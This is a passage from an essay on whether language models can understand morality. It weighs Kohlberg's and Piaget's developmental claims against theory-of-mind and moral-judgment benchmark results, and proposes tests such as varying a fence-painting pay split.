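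SimpleToM comes closer, because the judgment depends on a false belief and 21 models took the same test. "Was that reasonable?" isn't strictly a moral question, but blaming Mary for buying mouldy chips is much the same mistake as blaming Anna for the cake. Across the published scores, models that were better at recognising what a character knows were, if anything, slightly worse at judging her behaviour (the correlation is about -0.17). Claude 3 Opus scored 98.3 and 9.6 on the two questions, while the much weaker Ministral 8B scored 62.5 and 50.0, probably by guessing. A high score on one question therefore doesn't predict a high score on the other. This doesn't show that understanding beliefs makes a model harsher, because a tendency to answer "no" could produce some of the pattern.

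The reminder experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the prompt and measured the effect on the models' judgments. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its earlier answer about the character's awareness raised its judgment score from 24.9 to 84.1 percent. GPT-4o's score rose only to 42.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 10.0 to 25.8 percent. *Applying theory of mind*, an article from Ai2, the institute that developed the test, reports that GPT-4o reached 94.7 percent when the reminder was combined with a special step-by-step prompt. Taking account of what a character is aware of can therefore improve a model's judgment, as it does for children, but some models need a great deal of prompting.

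A model can get better at predicting behaviour while its judgments get worse. When Saxena and colleagues gave the small Llama model worked examples, its correct predictions rose from 28.9 to 66.0 percent, but its correct judgments fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

Comparing these results with moral-stage scores doesn't clarify whether models can take another's perspective. DeepSeek-R1 made the best judgments in SimpleToM but scored near chance on the Defining Issues Test, while GPT-4o did nearly the opposite. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to reason scored reliably higher on moral stage than others, but this links moral stage to reasoning in general rather than to perspective-taking. All their models tended to do worse on dilemmas that called for emotional subtlety, where understanding other people's viewpoints should help most.

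A model may reach the same moral verdict as people but view those involved differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can agree with people about an act while disagreeing about why somebody did it. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4, like people, blamed a driverless system more than a human driver for the same crash, and they suggest that this shared bias may have different causes. The models' agreement with people also varied by topic when Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies from moral and legal psychology with four models.

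A proper test would look for models that judge accidents well but can't identify what the person believed, a combination that Kohlberg's theory rules out. The strongest models are unsuitable because nearly all of them answer the belief question correctly. Researchers would need weaker models, or copies saved during training, that fail the belief question often enough for the absence of this combination to be informative. They would also need some stories in which the character knows about the danger, so that a model couldn't score well by excusing everyone.

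## Would a machine need these capacities to understand morality?

A language model that judged accidents fairly without knowing what anyone believed might count against Kohlberg's theory, or it might only show that the theory is about children. Which conclusion follows depends on what it means for a moral stage to *require* a simpler ability. The findings from children could support three different claims about this requirement, concerning order, composition and evidence.

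### Three meanings of "requires"

Most developmental studies test whether children acquire the simpler cognitive or perspective-taking ability before the moral one. That order doesn't automatically apply to machines. Nearly all children walk before they ride a bicycle, but an engineer could build a robot that rides a bicycle and can't walk. Children's bodies, schools and friendships may all affect the order in which they learn things. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) write in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* that "models have no childhood". A language model is trained on essays about Kant and stories about sharing toys in the same mass of text.

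On the composition claim, a moral judgment partly consists of the simpler operation, just as working out 3 x (9 + 2) partly consists of adding. If this is true, it applies to anything that makes the judgment, whatever its history. It also covers less than Kohlberg's correspondence between moral and cognitive stages, because comparing two people's claims doesn't obviously involve comparing amounts of water in two glasses, as a conservation task does. A machine's abilities may not form the organised wholes that Kohlberg expected in people, so a model that fails such a task might still weigh people's claims properly.

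A system can also give an answer without working it out. A table of stored answers would return 33 for 3 x (9 + 2) without adding or multiplying. So the claim about composition applies only to judgments that a system works out.

A high moral score is good evidence of the simpler ability only if people without that ability rarely score high. Suppose 90 percent of children who can take another's perspective give a good Stage 3 answer, while only 5 percent of children who can't take another's perspective give one, perhaps by repeating a parent. If half of a class has the ability, the chance that a child who answers well has it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95 percent.

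Now suppose that models with the ability answer well 90 percent of the time, and models without it still do so 80 percent of the time because they learned from so many good answers. If half of all models have the ability, the chance that a model that answers well has it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53 percent, which is hardly better than the 50 percent we started with. These figures are invented, but they show why the same answer can be strong evidence of the ability in a child and very weak evidence in a model. Models' scores would be better evidence if the test couldn't be passed by imitation.

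### Goertzel and Bugaj's stages for artificial minds

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. They had already adapted Piaget's theory for machines, describing infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive stages partly by how a system controls its own inferences. In 2008 they presented a matching theory of ethical stages at AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) sets out the scheme, which the table summarizes.

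| Ethical stage | Cognitive basis | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Erratic empathy, with no consistent regard for others' rights or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | A common-sense grasp of the Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order |
| Mature | Formal | Coherent principles, and empathy that reason extends to unfamiliar people |
| Enlightened | Reflexive | Readiness to revise one's deepest beliefs, and doubt about moral certainty |

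Kohlberg would have disagreed with the second row, because he held that a person limited to concrete operations could not go beyond Stage 2. Goertzel and Bugaj also drew on Gilligan's work on care, and held that a mind must combine empathy with reasoning about justice to become ethically mature.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that teachers should follow this order. A lesson on the abstract nature of justice wouldn't help a system that had not yet learned to share with its peers, because it couldn't connect the lesson to anything it knew. They planned to have human players teach game characters in a shared virtual world by rewarding or reproaching the characters' choices and explaining why. Bugaj and Goertzel added in a related essay, *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, that nobody should expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has experienced or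 observed many examples of it in action.

Goertzel and Pitt didn't want to copy human development completely. They traced human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a robot or a text program doesn't have, and they recommended giving machines more explicit and stable goals than people have. If children develop in a certain order partly because of their bodies and families, there is less reason to expect the same order in a machine that has neither.

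Developers built language models in almost the opposite way. The models could write about abstract justice before anyone had taught them to share. So a system can evidently produce the language of the later stages without going through the earlier ones. Goertzel and Pitt could reply that this is the disconnected knowledge they warned about, and the models' trouble applying information about people's beliefs fits that reply.

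It isn't clear whether reading counts as observation in Bugaj and Goertzel's sense. A model's training text describes more broken promises than any child will see. To test the proposal, researchers could teach similar systems the same lessons in different orders, then compare how well they judge unfamiliar cases.

### Exchanging the positions in a division

A worked case makes the claim about composition easier to test. Priya and Tom paint a fence together for $90. Priya works four hours and takes $60, while Tom works two hours and takes $30. A model's answer is that this split is fair because each gets $15 an hour. If the model produced that answer by comparing hours with pay, the answer should change only when the relation between hours and pay changes.

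| Version | Priya | Tom | Verdict if pay should match hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 hours, $60 | 2 hours, $30 | Fair |
| Positions exchanged | 2 hours, $30 | 4 hours, $60 | Fair |
| Only the pay exchanged | 4 hours, $30 | 2 hours, $60 | Unfair |
| Larger gap in pay | 4 hours, $80 | 2 hours, $10 | Unfair |
| Equal hours | 3 hours, $60 | 3 hours, $30 | Unfair |

When Priya and Tom swap places, only the names attached to the work and the money change, but a model that favours Priya may still change its verdict. A model that labels everything fair passes this check but fails when they swap only their pay, since Priya would then get $7.50 an hour and Tom $30. A model that just checks whether the person who worked longer got more fails the fourth version, where Priya gets $20 an hour and Tom $5.

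A researcher should also have Priya and then Tom ask whether the division is fair. A model that favors whoever is asking will give them different answers. This version comes closest to Kohlberg's ideal role-taking, in which people must be able to stand by a claim from either position.

Such checks are necessary because trivial changes can affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld because the way researchers presented the options had biased the results. If a model's verdict changes when Priya and Tom swap positions, a researcher should check whether new labels alone have the same effect.

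Passing all these checks would show that the verdict depends on the right facts, but not that the model has the right principle. A model that accepts only equal shares would be consistent in calling all five versions unfair.

Exchanging positions also goes wrong if we apply it too literally. In Bugaj and Goertzel's example, parents who wouldn't want their child to wipe their bottoms might conclude from the Golden Rule that they shouldn't wipe the child's. The parents need to imagine being as helpless as the child. Similarly, if Tom stopped after two hours because he hurt his back, someone in his position might reasonably ask for more than $30. A researcher has to decide whether the injury matters before she can say what the verdict should be.

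*Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015) objects to relying on a single decision procedure that aims at universal principles like the Golden Rule, and recommends an approach based on dialogue instead. In a real dialogue, Tom could explain how the injury affected him, so the judge wouldn't have to guess. Piaget's marble players settled their rules in a similar way, by arguing with one another.

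But a spreadsheet formula could pass all five versions in the table just by dividing each person's pay by their hours and checking whether the results were equal. Hardly anyone would say the spreadsheet understands fairness, so understanding must involve more than giving the right answers.

### Hills on understanding why

In an influential 2009 article, "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology", the British philosopher Alison Hills distinguished knowing *that* an act is wrong from understanding *why* it is wrong. In one of her examples, Eleanor takes a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, because she has no grasp of the reasons.

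According to Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong has several related abilities. In the fence case, that person can follow someone else's explanation of why the division is unfair and explain it in their own words. They can work out from the hours and the pay that the division is unfair, and if told only that it is unfair, they can find the reason among the facts. They can also do these last two things in similar cases, such as when two friends share a taxi but travel different distances.

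The spreadsheet can only turn the hours and pay into a verdict. It can't take the taxi into account until somebody writes another formula.

A language model can do much more, but explaining a verdict is the ability it could most easily imitate. We learn more by changing the reasons and seeing whether the model's verdict changes with them, or by giving it an unfamiliar verdict and seeing whether it can find reasons that support it. The exchanges between Priya and Tom also test these abilities.

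A model that has been further trained to give answers people approve of is in some ways like Eleanor. Its verdicts may be reliable because the people who rated its answers had good judgment. The comparison isn't exact, since the model's training text also contained a huge number of moral arguments, while Eleanor asked for none. But a system that had only learned which verdicts people approve of would have no good way to judge a case those people had never considered.

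Hills was writing about people, but none of these abilities depends on having had a childhood or on understanding how pendulums work.

### Proposals for testing moral competence

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for tests that would require something similar. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, described it to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The researchers think competence would be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale, for example if it had to decide who gets an organ transplant.

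The roadmap discusses three difficulties, one of which the researchers call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. May and his colleagues recommend new questions that are hard for a model to answer by guessing what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination that turns a father into a half-brother, presumably because it resembles incest without being incest. They also recommend repeating questions in different wordings and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple choice.

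Another difficulty is that the same consideration can matter in one context and not in another. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people accept it when planning a surprise party. The day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference. The roadmap therefore suggests writing questions in which researchers can change details, some morally relevant and some not. The five versions of the fence case follow the same idea.

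The last difficulty is pluralism. May says that moral norms vary between cultures, so different cultures may need different tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that a model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. A model might tell one pair of painters to divide their money by hours and another pair to divide it equally. We would need to ask it more questions to find out whether it was responding sensibly to two local customs or to a small difference in wording.

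May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might.

Other groups have proposed more specific measures. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, gives reasons for them, combines them into a judgment, and notices when it needs more information. On standard vignettes, the six models they tested generally did better than people without ethics training. But when they hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people.

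That reversal is a good reason to distrust high scores on the Heinz dilemma. Kohlberg had already removed nearly everything from the story except the conflict, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick out what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar review 69 papers on testing models' moral abilities and argue that researchers have focused too much on whether verdicts match those of humans. They recommend also assessing the quality and consistency of the reasoning.

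Someone or something still has to judge that quality. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that using another language model as the judge creates a bootstrapping problem, since we would first need to know that the judge can recognise what matters morally. It proposes checking instead whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes to a case that shouldn't matter. Its cases vary the type of moral concern and the social setting, from close relationships to distant ones. This method doesn't need a trusted judge of each answer, but a model can be consistently wrong, like the one that accepts only equal shares.

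*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. This suits a system that didn't develop as people do, though the paper's subtitle says that current AI agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of moral reasoning in AI mostly measure what models value and neglect whether they can work out what those values require in practice. For example, a model could rank fairness above all else and still not know how to pay Priya and Tom fairly.

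These proposals all test moral judgment more directly, without requiring a model to reach a Kohlberg stage or solve Piaget's tasks. That seems sensible, because the link between cognitive and moral ability is much less certain in models than in children.

### Does anything have to matter to the machine?

Suppose a future model passed all of these tests. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, a system understands moral reasons if it responds to them as someone with understanding would across enough different cases, whatever its material or history. Functionalists can still deny that the spreadsheet understands fairness, because its one formula has almost no connection to anything else. They would care about Kohlberg's claim only as a claim about composition.

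Others think understanding morality requires concern, feeling or a personal stake in what happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if we reserve the term for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This leaves open whether we should use the term so strictly.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz took a firmer position in 2021. She argued that only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them, and that moral agents need this understanding. If she is right, a machine without feelings couldn't become a moral agent just by reasoning better. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a study of how language models judge harmless taboo acts, also starts from the view that human moral judgment is driven by emotion, which these models don't experience.

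Ideal role-taking shows why these views are attractive. A person who imagines being Heinz's wife knows what fear feels like and can also die. It is hard to say what a system that can't die or suffer would be imagining when it put itself in her place.

A functionalist could reply that people regularly make good judgments about harms they can't experience. A man can understand why it is wrong to deny a woman pain relief during childbirth. But he has presumably felt other kinds of pain, so his case doesn't show that someone who had never felt pain could understand this wrong. Research on psychopathy doesn't settle the question either, since it is uncertain whether psychopathic people lack empathy or moral knowledge.

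Part of this disagreement is about the word "understand". Véliz and a functionalist could agree about every answer a model gives and still disagree about whether it understands morality. In practice, what a model needs depends more on how we use it. To give advice, it mainly needs to identify the right reasons. If it acts on its own, it also needs to give other people's interests some weight in what it does, and researchers can test that without settling whether it feels anything.

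### If people reach maturity at Stages 3 and 4

If Gibbs's revision is right, a person can judge maturely without a theory of rights, so a machine shouldn't need one either.

Gibbs's revision also makes the models' scores look less unusual. Kasat and colleagues found the contrast between models and people at Stages 5 and 6, but Gibbs draws the main line between Stages 2 and 3. In Kasat and colleagues' figures, 99 percent of the models' answers and about 85 percent of people's are at Stage 3 or higher. Under Gibbs's revision, much of the difference between models and people comes from how often they add moral philosophy to their answers.

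Gibbs wouldn't have to count all of those answers as mature, though, because a sophisticated theory such as Hobbes's can rest on a simple morality. To score a model's philosophical answer, a researcher would have to check whether it also involves an ordinary understanding of how one person's claims relate to another's.

This makes the machine's task harder in one respect. To understand why Tom objects to a division, a model must consider it from his side, using what he knows and wants. That requires the kind of perspective-taking that several models managed only after a reminder, though it doesn't require the idea of a social contract.

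Gibbs also holds that understanding unfairness motivates people to correct it. If that motive is part of understanding, a system that recognised an unfair division but had no tendency to correct it would not fully understand it. This would bring the functionalists closer to those who require concern, because producing that motive would be one of the things understanding does. A researcher could ask a model to pay Priya and Tom from a list with the wrong amounts, without mentioning fairness, and see whether it questioned the amounts. The model might question them only because its training rewards catching errors, so she would also need, for comparison, a list with an equally obvious mistake that was unfair to nobody.
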